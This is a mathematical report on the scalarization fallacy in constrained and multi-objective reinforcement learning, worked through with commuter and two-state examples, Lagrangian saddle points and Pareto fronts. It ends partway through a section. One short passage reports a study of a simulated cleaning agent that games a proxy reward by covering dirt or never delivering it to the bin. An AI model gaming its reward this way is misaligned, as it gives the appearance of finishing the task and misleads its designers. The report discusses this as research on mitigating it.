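# The scalarization fallacy in multi-objective and constrained reinforcement learning, and the trouble with solving the Lagrangian max-min problem

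## Decision processes with several rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The basic theory assumes a single reward, but most practical tasks have more than one. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a water reservoir whose operators want to generate power, supply irrigation and avoid floods, but cannot do as well as possible on all three at once. Two formal models cover such tasks. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the rewards separate and looks for good trade-offs among them. Constrained reinforcement learning maximises one reward while requiring each of the others to reach a threshold.

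In either problem, the rewards can be weighted and added to give a single reward to maximise. For constrained problems, the method of Lagrange multipliers supplies the weights. The scalarization fallacy is the mistaken inference that maximising the sum with those weights must produce the best policy that satisfies the constraints. The mistake is easy to make because nearly every step leading to it is correct.

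### One reward

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. At each step the process is in some state $s$, the decision-maker takes an action $a$ and collects a reward $r(s,a)$, and the process moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A policy $\pi$ is the rule for picking actions. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state; a randomised policy draws its action from a probability distribution. The value of a policy is the expected discounted total of the reward,

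$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(S_t,A_t)\Big],$$

where the start state comes from a fixed distribution $\mu$. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the infinite sum finite.

Hayes and colleagues use the example of planning a journey, where a car may be faster than the subway but costs more. In a version with invented numbers, a commuter each morning either drives, which saves 20 minutes and costs 10 euros, or takes the subway, which saves no time and costs 2 euros. There is one state (morning), two actions and two rewards. The first reward, $r_0$, is the number of minutes saved, and the second, $r_1$, is the money spent, as a negative number. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 every day has a value of 10. So driving every day has values $V_0 = 200$ and $V_1 = -100$, and taking the subway every day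 has $V_0 = 0$ and $V_1 = -20$.

If only minutes mattered, the commuter would drive every day, and if only money mattered, the commuter would never drive. Neither case gives any reason to toss a coin in the morning. The same holds in general: every finite MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic, which is the first theorem in Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. A set of lecture notes, RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, proves it by way of the optimal value function $V^*(s)$, the most that any policy can earn from state $s$. This function satisfies

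$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big\},$$

and any policy that takes a maximising action in every state earns $V^*$ everywhere. Where two actions tie, either will do. Randomising between them does no harm, but it never earns anything extra, and the same deterministic policy is best from every starting state. Both conveniences can disappear once there are constraints, as the reinforcement learning theorist Szepesvári (2020) showed in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*: the best policy may have to randomise, and it may depend on where the process starts.

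### Preferences and thresholds

A multi-objective MDP replaces the single reward with a vector of rewards, so each policy has a vector of values. Two such vectors cannot always be ranked. Driving gives $(200, -100)$ and the subway $(0, -20)$, so each is better in one objective, and the values alone don't determine which is better overall. A taxi that saved 15 minutes for 14 euros would give $(150, -140)$, which is worse than driving in both objectives. In the terminology of Roijers and colleagues, one policy Pareto-dominates another if its value is at least as high in every objective and strictly higher in at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable value vectors that no other achievable vector dominates. It includes the vectors for driving and the subway but not the one for the taxi.

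Choosing a point on the front takes a preference over value vectors. The simplest kind is a weighted sum, or linear scalarization, $\sum_i w_i V_i$ with fixed weights $w_i$. Sometimes the weights have an obvious meaning. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mine that yields several minerals, where the weights are the market prices per kilo. But the main attraction of a weighted sum is computational, because weighting commutes with adding up over time and with taking expectations:

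$$\sum_i w_i V_i^\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_i w_i\, r_i(S_t,A_t)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the value of the single reward $\sum_i w_i r_i$, so maximising a weighted sum of values means solving an ordinary MDP, and every algorithm for ordinary MDPs applies unchanged. The equality generally fails when the preference is non-linear. The standard algorithms then no longer apply directly, because they need rewards to add up over time.

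A constrained MDP (CMDP) takes a threshold where the multi-objective model takes a preference. One reward, $r_0$, is the objective. The others, $r_1,\dots,r_n$, each come with a threshold $\theta_i$, and the problem is

$$\max_\pi V_0^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i^\pi \ge \theta_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,n.$$

Nobody has to decide how many minutes a euro is worth, but the thresholds do impose a strict priority. Roijers and colleagues point out that a policy that misses a constraint ranks below every policy that meets them all, however well it does on the objective. Once a policy meets the spending threshold, saving another euro doesn't improve its ranking.

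Suppose the commuter sets a discounted budget of 60 euros, so that $\theta_1 = -60$. Driving every day exceeds the budget, while taking the subway every day stays within it but saves no time. Driving with probability $p$ each morning gives $V_0 = 200p$ and $V_1 = -20 - 80p$, so the budget allows $p$ up to one half. The best policy is therefore to drive with probability one half each morning, which earns $(100, -60)$.

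### Occupancy measures and the linear program

Instead of choosing at random, a commuter might alternate, taking the subway today and the car tomorrow. This rule depends on yesterday's choice, so a policy that depends only on the current state cannot follow it. Its values are about $V_0 = 94.7$ and $V_1 = -57.9$, exactly the same as those of driving with probability 0.474 each day. The match follows from an especially useful property of CMDPs.

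The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends on each state-action pair:

$$x^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr(S_t = s, A_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. (Some texts, RL Theory among them, leave it out.) To get from shares to values, sum over state-action pairs first and over time second. Then, as Szepesvári shows,

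$$(1-\gamma)\,V_i^\pi = \sum_{s,a} x^\pi(s,a)\, r_i(s,a).$$

The rewards on the right are fixed numbers, so every value is linear in the occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same value for every reward. The alternating commuter and the commuter with the biased coin both have a discounted driving share of 0.474, so their values are equal.

Not every list of shares is achievable, because the process has to get into a state before it can spend time there. The share of time in each state must equal the share that starts there plus the share that flows in from elsewhere:

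$$\sum_a x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s\mid s',a')\, x(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s.$$

The measure of every policy, with or without memory, satisfies these equations. Conversely, any nonnegative $x$ that satisfies them is the measure of a memoryless policy. In state $s$, this policy takes action $a$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$, and in states the process never visits, it can take any action. So memoryless policies are enough in a CMDP, as long as they may randomise.

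The achievable measures are thus the solutions of finitely many linear equations and inequalities. They form a convex polytope, a bounded body with flat faces and corners, so any mixture of two achievable measures is also achievable. One way to achieve a mixture is to toss a coin at the start and follow one policy or the other from then on. For the commuter, the polytope is a line segment from "always subway" to "always drive".

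Put these facts together and the CMDP becomes a linear program, the problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r_0(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r_i(s,a) \ge (1-\gamma)\,\theta_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,n, \\
& \text{and the flow equations above.}
\end{aligned}$$

Standard software can solve it when the states are few enough to list. A polytope is closed and bounded, so if at least one policy meets the constraints, an optimal policy exists. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) gives this argument for processes that end after a fixed number of steps.

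The picture also gives a second reason why ordinary MDPs never need randomised policies. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner (possibly at other points as well), and the corners of this polytope correspond to deterministic policies. A constraint removes part of the polytope, which can create new corners partway along the old edges. In the commuter's case, it cuts the segment in half, and the new endpoint is the policy of flipping a fair coin.

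### The Lagrangian

The Lagrangian moves the constraints into the objective. For each constraint take the margin $V_i - \theta_i$, which is negative when the policy misses the threshold, multiply it by a nonnegative number $\lambda_i$, and add:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_0^\pi + \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i\,(V_i^\pi - \theta_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

The number $\lambda_i$ is the multiplier of constraint $i$. The policy maximises $L$ and the multipliers minimise it.

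The reason for minimising over the multipliers is that it enforces the constraints. Hold a policy fixed. If it meets every threshold, all the margins are zero or positive, no choice of $\lambda$ can bring $L$ below $V_0$, and $\lambda = 0$ brings it exactly there. If some margin is negative, raising that multiplier lowers $L$ without limit. A commuter who drives three days in four has $V_0 = 150$ and overshoots the budget by 20, so $L = 150 - 20\lambda$, which is $-50$ at $\lambda = 10$ and $-1850$ at $\lambda = 100$. In short,

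$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi,\lambda) = \begin{cases} V_0^\pi & \text{if } \pi \text{ meets every constraint,} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

(Strictly this is an infimum, since no finite $\lambda$ attains $-\infty$.) A policy that maximises this quantity satisfies all the constraints whenever some policy can, and it has the highest $V_0$ among the policies that do. So the max-min problem $\max_\pi \min_\lambda L(\pi,\lambda)$ is the CMDP rewritten without explicit constraints. It is called the primal problem.

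Reversing the order of the maximum and minimum gives the dual problem, $\min_\lambda \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$, where the policy is chosen after the multipliers. For fixed $\lambda$ the thresholds contribute only a constant, so the inner maximisation is an ordinary MDP with reward $r_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i r_i$, a weighted sum with weight 1 on the objective.

The two orders can give different answers for an arbitrary function, but they give the same answer for a finite CMDP with at least one feasible policy. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) writes out the dual of the CMDP's linear program, which has one variable per state and one per constraint. The constraint variables are the multipliers, and at the optimum the state variables, weighted by the start distribution, sum to the optimal value for the combined reward. A feasible, bounded linear program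 and its dual have the same optimal value, so the two orders agree. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) extended the linear-programming and Lagrangian treatment to processes with countably many states, under conditions on their dynamics.

A saddle point is a pair $(\pi^*,\lambda^*)$ from which neither side gains by changing alone:

$$L(\pi,\lambda^*) \;\le\; L(\pi^*,\lambda^*) \;\le\; L(\pi^*,\lambda) \qquad \text{for all } \pi \text{ and all } \lambda \ge 0.$$

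The left inequality means no policy achieves a higher $L$ than $\pi^*$ when the multipliers are $\lambda^*$. The right one means no multipliers give a lower $L$ than $\lambda^*$ when the policy is $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ satisfies every constraint. A policy that forms a saddle point with some multipliers is optimal for the CMDP. The fallacy comes from checking only the left inequality.

For the commuter, $L = 200p + \lambda(40 - 80p)$, and the saddle point is $p = \tfrac12$, $\lambda = 2.5$. The multiplier sets how many minutes a euro is worth. Driving saves 20 minutes for 8 extra euros, or 2.5 minutes per euro, so at $\lambda = 2.5$ the commuter gains nothing by driving more or less. At $p = \tfrac12$ the term in brackets is zero, so changing $\lambda$ doesn't change $L$ either.

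*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also bounds the optimal multiplier. Suppose some policy $\bar\pi$ satisfies the constraint with a margin of at least $\xi > 0$. With one constraint, the optimal multiplier is then at most $(V_0^{\pi^*} - V_0^{\bar\pi})/\xi$. The subway meets the commuter's budget with a margin of 40 and is 100 minutes worse than the optimum, so the bound is $100/40 = 2.5$, which here equals the optimal multiplier. When even the safest policy has barely any margin, the bound is very large and does little to narrow the search for the multiplier.

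The same paper notes that the max-min problem is harder when policies are trained directly. In terms of occupancy measures, $L$ is linear in $x$ for fixed $\lambda$ and linear in $\lambda$ for fixed $x$, which makes the problem very well-behaved. In terms of a policy's action probabilities, $L$ is not concave, because changing what the policy does in one state changes how often it visits the others.

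### Signs

The rest of this report uses the convention above: policies maximise rewards, constraints read $V_i \ge \theta_i$, and the policy maximises $L$ while the multipliers minimise it. Ding and colleagues use it too, but many others do not. Szepesvári states the constraints the same way but negates the whole Lagrangian. Altman and *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) use expected costs instead of rewards. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) has a reward for the objective but upper limits for the constraints, $V_i \le \theta_i$. In these last four works, the policy minimises the Lagrangian and the multipliers maximise it, so their "min-max" problem is the max-min problem here.

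Translating means flipping the sign of the Lagrangian and, where constraints are upper limits, the signs of the constraint rewards and thresholds too. It is easy to drop a sign. Moskovitz and colleagues, for example, add the weighted constraint rewards to the objective in their combined reward, although with upper limits their own Lagrangian implies that these should be subtracted.

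## The scalarization fallacy: the argument and where it fails

The name comes from Szepesvári's March 2020 blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. Its fourth part is headed "Solving CMDPs -- the scalarization fallacy" and concludes that "Simple scalarization using optimal Lagrangian multipliers does not work." The mathematics was not new. Szepesvári credits Altman's textbook on constrained MDPs with the result that one can rewrite a CMDP as a linear program but not as an MDP with the same states and actions. The post added an explanation of why people expect otherwise and where their reasoning goes wrong.

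Two papers adopted the term in 2023. Moskovitz and colleagues used it as a section heading, and Ding and colleagues discussed it in an appendix with a worked example. Ding and colleagues write that people "often" call the mistake by this name, but the source they cite is the blog post.

### The argument

Take a finite CMDP in which at least one policy satisfies all the constraints. The tempting argument runs as follows.

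1. The Lagrangian has a saddle point $(\pi^*,\lambda^*)$, and $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy for the CMDP.
2. With the multipliers fixed at $\lambda^*$, no policy achieves a higher $L$ than $\pi^*$.
3. With the multipliers fixed at $\lambda^*$, $L$ is the value of the single reward $r_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i^* r_i$, minus the constant $\sum_i \lambda_i^*\theta_i$.
4. So solving the ordinary MDP with that reward solves the CMDP.

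Everything before the last line is true. Linear-programming duality gives the saddle point, and the next two steps follow from the definitions of a saddle point and of $L$.

These facts prove that $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy for the combined reward. The conclusion depends on the converse, that any optimal policy for the combined reward is optimal for the CMDP. An MDP can have many optimal policies, and an algorithm that solves it may return any of them.

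Szepesvári refutes the argument by noting that an algorithm could always solve the combined problem with a deterministic policy, because every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. But in some CMDPs every deterministic policy is suboptimal, so that solution would be wrong however good the multipliers are.

The claim that no policy beats $\pi^*$ requires multipliers that solve the dual problem, $\min_\lambda \max_\pi L$. Szepesvári defines $\lambda^*$ as the multipliers' best response to the optimal policy, and Moskovitz and colleagues describe it as the solution of the inner problem over the multipliers. Neither description is quite enough, because when the optimal policy meets a constraint with equality, that constraint contributes zero to $L$ whatever its multiplier, so every value of that multiplier is a best response. For the commuter who drives half the time, $\lambda = 0$ is a best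 response. With that multiplier, the combined reward counts only minutes, and the best policy is to drive every day. Solving the dual problem gives $\lambda = 2.5$ for the commuter, but even then the conclusion doesn't follow.

### Ties between policies

At $\lambda = 2.5$, driving and taking the subway tie on the commuter's combined reward, so every policy is optimal for that reward. An algorithm that breaks ties by taking the first action in its list will return a policy of driving every day or never driving, depending on which action is listed first.

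The same tie occurs whenever an optimal policy $\pi^*$ has to randomise. Its occupancy measure is then a mixture of the measures of several deterministic policies, each with positive weight. Since $L$ is linear in the occupancy measure, $L(\pi^*,\lambda^*)$ is the weighted average of the values of $L(\cdot,\lambda^*)$ at those deterministic policies. None of these values can be above the average, because $\pi^*$ maximises $L(\cdot,\lambda^*)$. So none can be below it either, and the deterministic policies all tie with $\pi^*$. Every mixture of them ties too, which is why Szepesvári says that the set of maximisers contains at least a line segment and hence infinitely many points.

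The tied policies differ in how they reach the same total. At the saddle point, each term $\lambda_i^*(V_i^{\pi^*}-\theta_i)$ is zero, so $L(\pi^*,\lambda^*) = V_0^{\pi^*}$. Any other maximiser $\pi$ has the same $L$, and rearranging gives

$$V_0^{\pi} - V_0^{\pi^*} = -\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i^*\,(V_i^{\pi} - \theta_i).$$

With one constraint and a positive multiplier, a policy that maximises the Lagrangian must violate the constraint if its return is higher than the constrained optimum's, and must have a lower return than that optimum if it satisfies the constraint with slack.

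The equation also shows what else a maximiser must satisfy in order to be optimal for the CMDP:

- feasibility: $V_i^\pi \ge \theta_i$ for every constraint;
- complementary slackness: $\lambda_i^*(V_i^\pi - \theta_i) = 0$ for every constraint, so that a constraint with a positive multiplier holds with equality.

If both conditions hold, the right-hand side is zero and $\pi$ earns the optimal $V_0$ within the constraints. Both are necessary. The commuter who always takes the subway is feasible but violates complementary slackness, because money is left unspent while the budget's multiplier is positive. If some constraint has a multiplier of zero, a maximiser can violate it without changing any term in the equation, so complementary slackness alone does not rule out the violation.

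*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves a related inequality for all policies, whether or not they maximise the Lagrangian. It assumes one constraint, and a policy that satisfies it with room to spare. In terms of rewards, the inequality is

$$V_0^\pi \le V_0^{\pi^*} + \lambda^* \max(0,\ \theta_1 - V_1^\pi).$$

A policy can thus beat the constrained optimum by at most $\lambda^*$ times the amount by which it misses the threshold. The maximisers that violate the constraint reach this limit, so they gain the most objective value per unit of violation. Returning one of them is therefore a particularly bad choice with respect to the constraint.

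Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) proved a more general version in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, without using the name. They consider problems where the goal is to minimise a convex function of the occupancy measure, a class that includes CMDPs. One such goal is to spread time as evenly as possible over states and actions. Their lemma states that, for some MDPs and some of these goals, no reward has exactly the same set of solutions as the goal. The proof is again that every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but a deterministic policy cannot spread its time evenly over the actions. A reward of zero everywhere does make the evenly spread policy optimal, but it makes every other policy optimal too, so its set of solutions is larger than the goal's.

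### A two-state example

Szepesvári's example has two states, left and right, while the commuter's problem has only one. In the left state, the decision-maker can stay, which earns 0 on both rewards, or go right, which earns $r_0 = 1$ and $r_1 = -1$. In the right state, the only option is to stay, which earns 1 on both rewards. The rewards conflict only on the move from left to right.

Set the discount factor to 0, so that only the first step counts, and the threshold to $\theta_1 = 0$. The process starts on the left with probability $3/4$, the figure that Ding and colleagues use. If $p$ is the probability of staying in the left state, the values are

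$$V_0 = \tfrac34(1-p) + \tfrac14 = 1 - \tfrac34 p, \qquad V_1 = -\tfrac34(1-p) + \tfrac14 = -\tfrac12 + \tfrac34 p.$$

The constraint $V_1 \ge 0$ requires $p \ge 2/3$. Since $V_0$ falls as $p$ rises, the unique optimum is $p = 2/3$, where $V_0 = 0.5$.

To find the multiplier, write out the Lagrangian:

$$L = 1 - \tfrac12\lambda - \tfrac34 p\,(1-\lambda).$$

When $\lambda < 1$, $L$ is largest at $p = 0$, where it equals $1 - \tfrac12\lambda$. When $\lambda > 1$, it is largest at $p = 1$, where it equals $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14\lambda$. This maximum falls until $\lambda = 1$ and then rises, so $\lambda^* = 1$. At $\lambda^*$, the term with $p$ is zero, so $L = 0.5$ for every policy.

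| Policy in the left state | $V_0$ | $V_1$ | $L$ at $\lambda^*=1$ | Constraint $V_1 \ge 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | violated |
| Stay with probability 1/3 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 | violated |
| Stay with probability 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | met with equality |
| Always stay | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | met with room to spare |

Under the combined reward $r_0 + r_1$, going right earns $1 - 1 = 0$ and staying earns 0, while the right state earns 2 regardless. Maximising $r_0 + r_1$ therefore does not determine which action to take in the left state. An algorithm that always goes right gets twice the permitted $V_0$ and breaks the constraint, while one that always stays satisfies the constraint but earns half of what it could. Changing the weight does not help, since any $\lambda$ below 1 makes going right strictly better and any $\lambda$ above 1 makes staying strictly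 better.

The example also works with a nonzero discount factor. Ding and colleagues set it to $1/4$ and the probability of starting on the left to $7/9$. The unique optimum is then to stay with probability one half. The multiplier is 2, and with it every policy again has the same Lagrangian, $8/9$.

### The comparison with rock-paper-scissors

Szepesvári explains the mistake with a game. Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors, and the loser pays the winner one forint. If Bob picks each option with probability one third, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she plays. Always playing rock is then a best response to Bob, but it's still a bad strategy because Bob could switch to paper and win every round. Alice can avoid being exploited only by also picking each option with probability one third.

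In a CMDP the policy has Alice's role and the multipliers have Bob's. Maximising $L(\cdot,\lambda^*)$ gives a best response to one fixed choice of multipliers. The CMDP asks for a policy that does well against whatever multipliers are worst for it, and the two-state example shows how different these can be:

- Always going right gives $L = 1 - \tfrac12\lambda$, which falls without limit as $\lambda$ grows.
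- Always staying gives $L = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14\lambda$, which falls to 0.25 at $\lambda = 0$.
- Staying with probability $2/3$ gives $L = 0.5$ for every $\lambda$.

All three are equally good at $\lambda = 1$, but only the last guarantees 0.5.

The analogy isn't exact. Ding and colleagues point out that in a CMDP the policy affects which states the process visits, while the multiplier only changes the payoff. Also, no one has to play against the finished policy. The multipliers' possible responses are a way to check whether the policy satisfies the constraints and whether it has given up reward to do so.

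Ding and colleagues also prove that saddle points are interchangeable. If two pairs of policy and multipliers are both saddle points, then swapping the multipliers between them gives two more saddle points. So a policy that solves the primal problem forms a saddle point with any multipliers that solve the dual. Choosing different optimal multipliers for the same CMDP therefore doesn't fix the fallacy. To solve the CMDP, a policy needs a further property that being a best response to $\lambda^*$ doesn't guarantee.

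### How much randomisation is necessary

An optimal policy may have to randomise, but not in every state. Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's textbook that a finite CMDP with $n$ constraints always has an optimal memoryless policy that randomises in at most $n$ states.

The bound comes from counting positive variables in the linear program, which has one flow equation for each of the $|S|$ states and one inequality for each of the $n$ constraints. If the program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner, where at most $|S| + n$ variables are positive. Each state that the process visits needs at least one positive variable, for the action taken there, which leaves at most $n$ for additional actions. (States that the process never visits drop out of both counts.) A constraint that holds with strict inequality uses one of these $n$, because its slack is also a positive variable. The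 policy at such a corner therefore has at most as many additional actions as constraints that it meets with equality.

Similar results hold beyond finite, discounted problems. For long-run average rewards, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) showed that some optimal policy randomises in at most one state per constraint. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) covered countably many states and showed that with $M$ constraints, some optimal memoryless policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. Such a policy may still have to randomise infinitely often, each time the process returns to a state where it randomises, and the paper constructs policies with memory that avoid this. *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes* (González Hernández and Villarreal, 2009) showed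 that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy is a mixture of at most $M+1$ deterministic ones.

So in a problem with a million states and one constraint, some optimal policy takes a fixed action in every state but one. The combined reward $r_0 + \lambda_1^* r_1$ narrows the choice in that state, since the actions the policy mixes must have equal value under it, but it can't determine their probabilities. In the two-state example, the constraint sets the probability of staying to $2/3$, the smallest value that keeps $V_1$ from going negative.

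In Szepesvári's example, when the probability $\beta$ of starting on the left exceeds $1/2$, the optimal policy stays with probability $(2\beta-1)/\beta$ and earns $V_0 = 2 - 2\beta$. When $\beta$ is just above $1/2$, this policy almost always goes right and earns almost 1. The only deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint always stays and earns just under $1/2$, the least that any policy can earn. Szepesvári uses this example to argue that allowing only deterministic policies can lose the entire difference in value between the best policy and the worst.

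### When the conclusion happens to be true

The optimal policy always maximises $L(\cdot,\lambda^*)$. If the maximiser is unique (counting policies with the same occupancy measure as one), it must be the optimal policy, and the inference succeeds. A linear function has a unique maximum on a polytope only at a corner, so this can happen only when the CMDP has a deterministic optimum.

Suppose the commuter can also take a tram, which saves 12 minutes and costs 5 euros, so that taking it every day gives $(120, -50)$. With a discounted budget of exactly 50 euros, the best policy is to take the tram every day. At $\lambda = 2.5$ the combined daily reward is $-0.5$ for the tram and $-5$ for both the car and the subway, so maximising it selects the tram. Any multiplier strictly between 1.6 and 4 does the same. But 1.6 and 4 are also optimal multipliers, and at those values the tram ties with the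 car and the subway respectively. So even when the best policy is deterministic, maximising the combined reward at an optimal multiplier may not recover it. If the budget rises to 51 euros, the best policy mixes the tram with the car, and the only optimal multiplier is 1.6, where the two tie. A KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference policy, can make the maximiser unique even when the budget doesn't exactly match the cost of a deterministic policy. This matters in language-model training.

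The inference can also succeed when the constraint does not bind. With a budget of 120 euros, the commuter can drive every day and have 20 left over. Complementary slackness then gives $\lambda^* = 0$, so the combined reward is the minutes saved, and maximising it gives the correct policy unless there is a tie. If a toll road took exactly as long as the ordinary road but pushed spending above 120 euros, the two routes would earn the same reward, and maximising it could select the toll road.

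Moskovitz and colleagues describe an exception for extreme thresholds, using an argument they call relatively informal. Suppose $V_1$ always lies between 0 and some maximum $B$. If the threshold is $B$, the margin $V_1 - B$ is never positive, so the multiplier never falls during training. The multiplier keeps rising as long as the policy misses the threshold, and the policy increasingly maximises $r_1$ and ignores $r_0$. If the threshold is 0, every policy meets it, so the multiplier drops to zero and the policy maximises $r_0$ alone. In both cases one reward dominates, and the problem is close to an ordinary MDP. They illustrate this with a simulated walking robot that has to keep its height below a limit. A single reward dominated at limits of 0.1 and 1.0, but in a run they show in detail, the policy swung between walking normally and lying on the ground.

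Their argument is about the path the multiplier takes, and it doesn't remove the tie at $\lambda^*$. If we reduce the budget to 21 euros for the commuter with only the car and the subway, 1 euro above the minimum possible spend, the best policy drives on 1.25% of mornings. The optimal multiplier is still 2.5, and driving every day still maximises the Lagrangian there, while overspending by 79 euros. But if training pushes the multiplier above 2.5 and leaves it there, the commuter takes the subway every day, which leaves 1 euro unspent and loses 2.5 minutes compared with the best policy. That error is small, and it disappears at a budget of exactly 20 euros. So for a threshold near the extreme, a multiplier that is too high can give a better policy than the optimal multiplier does if the tie is broken badly.

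### Wrong weights and wrong rewards

Two other complaints about weighted sums are common. Both are often justified, but neither is the scalarization fallacy.

One complaint is that the weights are hard to guess. In a survey of Lagrangian methods, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) objects that users must often choose the multiplier "without much intuition". *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested nine penalty weights, from 0 to 1, on an agent that had to reach a goal without entering lava. When the algorithm added up the weighted rewards directly, a weight of 0.01 already brought lava visits close to their minimum, so larger weights changed little. When it instead weighted each reward's advantage, a measure of how much better than average an attempt did, the lava rate responded more gradually. The same weight can evidently have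 quite different effects depending on where an algorithm applies it. Better tuning might solve that problem, but it wouldn't help in the two-state example, where the trouble occurs at the correct weight, which is exactly 1.

The other complaint is that the rewards themselves are wrong. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) studies a simulated cleaning agent that learns from a proxy for the reward its designers care about. The agent can raise the proxy without raising the true reward by covering dirt, or by picking it up and never delivering it to the bin. The paper assigns a cost to both behaviours, with a multiplier that stays fixed throughout training. A perfect CMDP solver that received only the proxy would still cover dirt, because the proxy differs from the true objective. But better rewards don't break ties. Even if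 $r_0$ and $r_1$ in the two-state example measure exactly what the designer wants, always going right still maximises their sum.

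## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can find

In the two-state example, the correct weight doesn't determine which policy to choose, and every other weight leads to the wrong one. A designer with no particular threshold in mind might instead solve the problem for many sets of weights and choose among the resulting value vectors. This works only if some set of weights produces the trade-off the designer would have wanted, which depends mainly on which policies the designer allows.

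### A point that no weights select

Suppose a one-step process has two rewards and three actions. Action A earns $(10,0)$, B earns $(4,4)$ and C earns $(0,10)$. No action dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front if the decision-maker must pick one action and can't randomize. With weight $w$ on the first reward and $1-w$ on the second, A scores $10w$, B scores 4 and C scores $10(1-w)$. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least one half, so the better of A and C always scores at least 5, which is more than B scores.

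No weights select B, then. Yet someone who needs at least 3 of each reward, and cannot randomise, has no other option.

If the decision-maker can toss a coin between A and C, the expected values are $(5,5)$, which dominates B. The Pareto front becomes the line segment from A to C, which excludes B. Maximizing a weighted sum never selects B, with or without mixing, but it misses a good trade-off only when mixing is impossible.

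An undominated point is usually called "supported" if it maximises some weighted sum with nonnegative weights, not all zero, and "unsupported" otherwise. When there are finitely many policies, a point maximises a weighted sum with all weights positive exactly when no mixture of the available points dominates it. If B earned $(6,6)$, it would lie above the segment from A to C and would maximise the weighted sum for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6. At $(5,5)$ it would lie on the segment and tie with A and C at $w = \tfrac12$.

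### Why free mixing makes every Pareto point reachable

Values are linear in the occupancy measure, and the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope. The achievable value vectors therefore also form a polytope, which is convex.

Let $v^*$ be a point on its Pareto front, and consider all the vectors $u$ that are higher than $v^*$ in every objective. None of them is achievable. They form a convex set, so a flat boundary separates them from the achievable vectors. In other words, there are weights $w$, not all zero, with

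$$w \cdot v \le w \cdot u \quad \text{for every achievable } v \text{ and every such } u.$$

No weight can be negative, because increasing the corresponding coordinate of $u$ would then decrease the right-hand side without limit. Letting $u$ approach $v^*$ gives $w \cdot v \le w \cdot v^*$, so $v^*$ maximises the weighted sum.

Conversely, any maximiser of a sum with strictly positive weights is on the Pareto front, since a point that dominated it would have a larger sum. This can fail if a weight is zero. With all the weight on the first reward, A's $(10,0)$ would tie with an option worth $(10,3)$, which dominates it.

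With free mixing, every point on the front is optimal for some choice of weights, but the weights often cannot single out a particular point. The segment from A to C contains infinitely many Pareto points, and those strictly between A and C are optimal only at $w = \tfrac12$. At that weight, every point on the segment scores 5, just as policies tie at an optimal multiplier, so a solver may return A when the user wants $(5,5)$.

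The argument needs free mixing, and random actions alone do not guarantee that. Suppose the process lasts two steps. Taking action $a$ twice earns $(10,0)$, taking $b$ twice earns $(0,10)$, and one of each earns nothing. If the policy can see neither which step it is on nor what it did before, it has to take $a$ with the same probability $p$ both times, so its values are

$$\big(10p^2,\; 10(1-p)^2\big).$$

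This curve lies below the segment, and at $p = \tfrac12$ it gives only $(2.5, 2.5)$. Any weighted sum of the two values is a convex function of $p$, so its maximum is at $p=0$ or $p=1$, and every policy in between is undominated but unsupported. Tossing one coin before the first step would give $(5,5)$, but the policy would have to remember the result.

### Stationary policies and a remedy for ties

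A policy that sees the current state does not need such a memory. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the value vectors of stationary policies (the memoryless policies of the earlier sections, which may randomise) form a convex set in a finite discounted MDP. They were arguing against the belief that this set is irregular in shape and that weighted sums therefore miss part of the front. They found this belief in more than a decade of work, including the surveys by Roijers and colleagues and by Hayes and colleagues.

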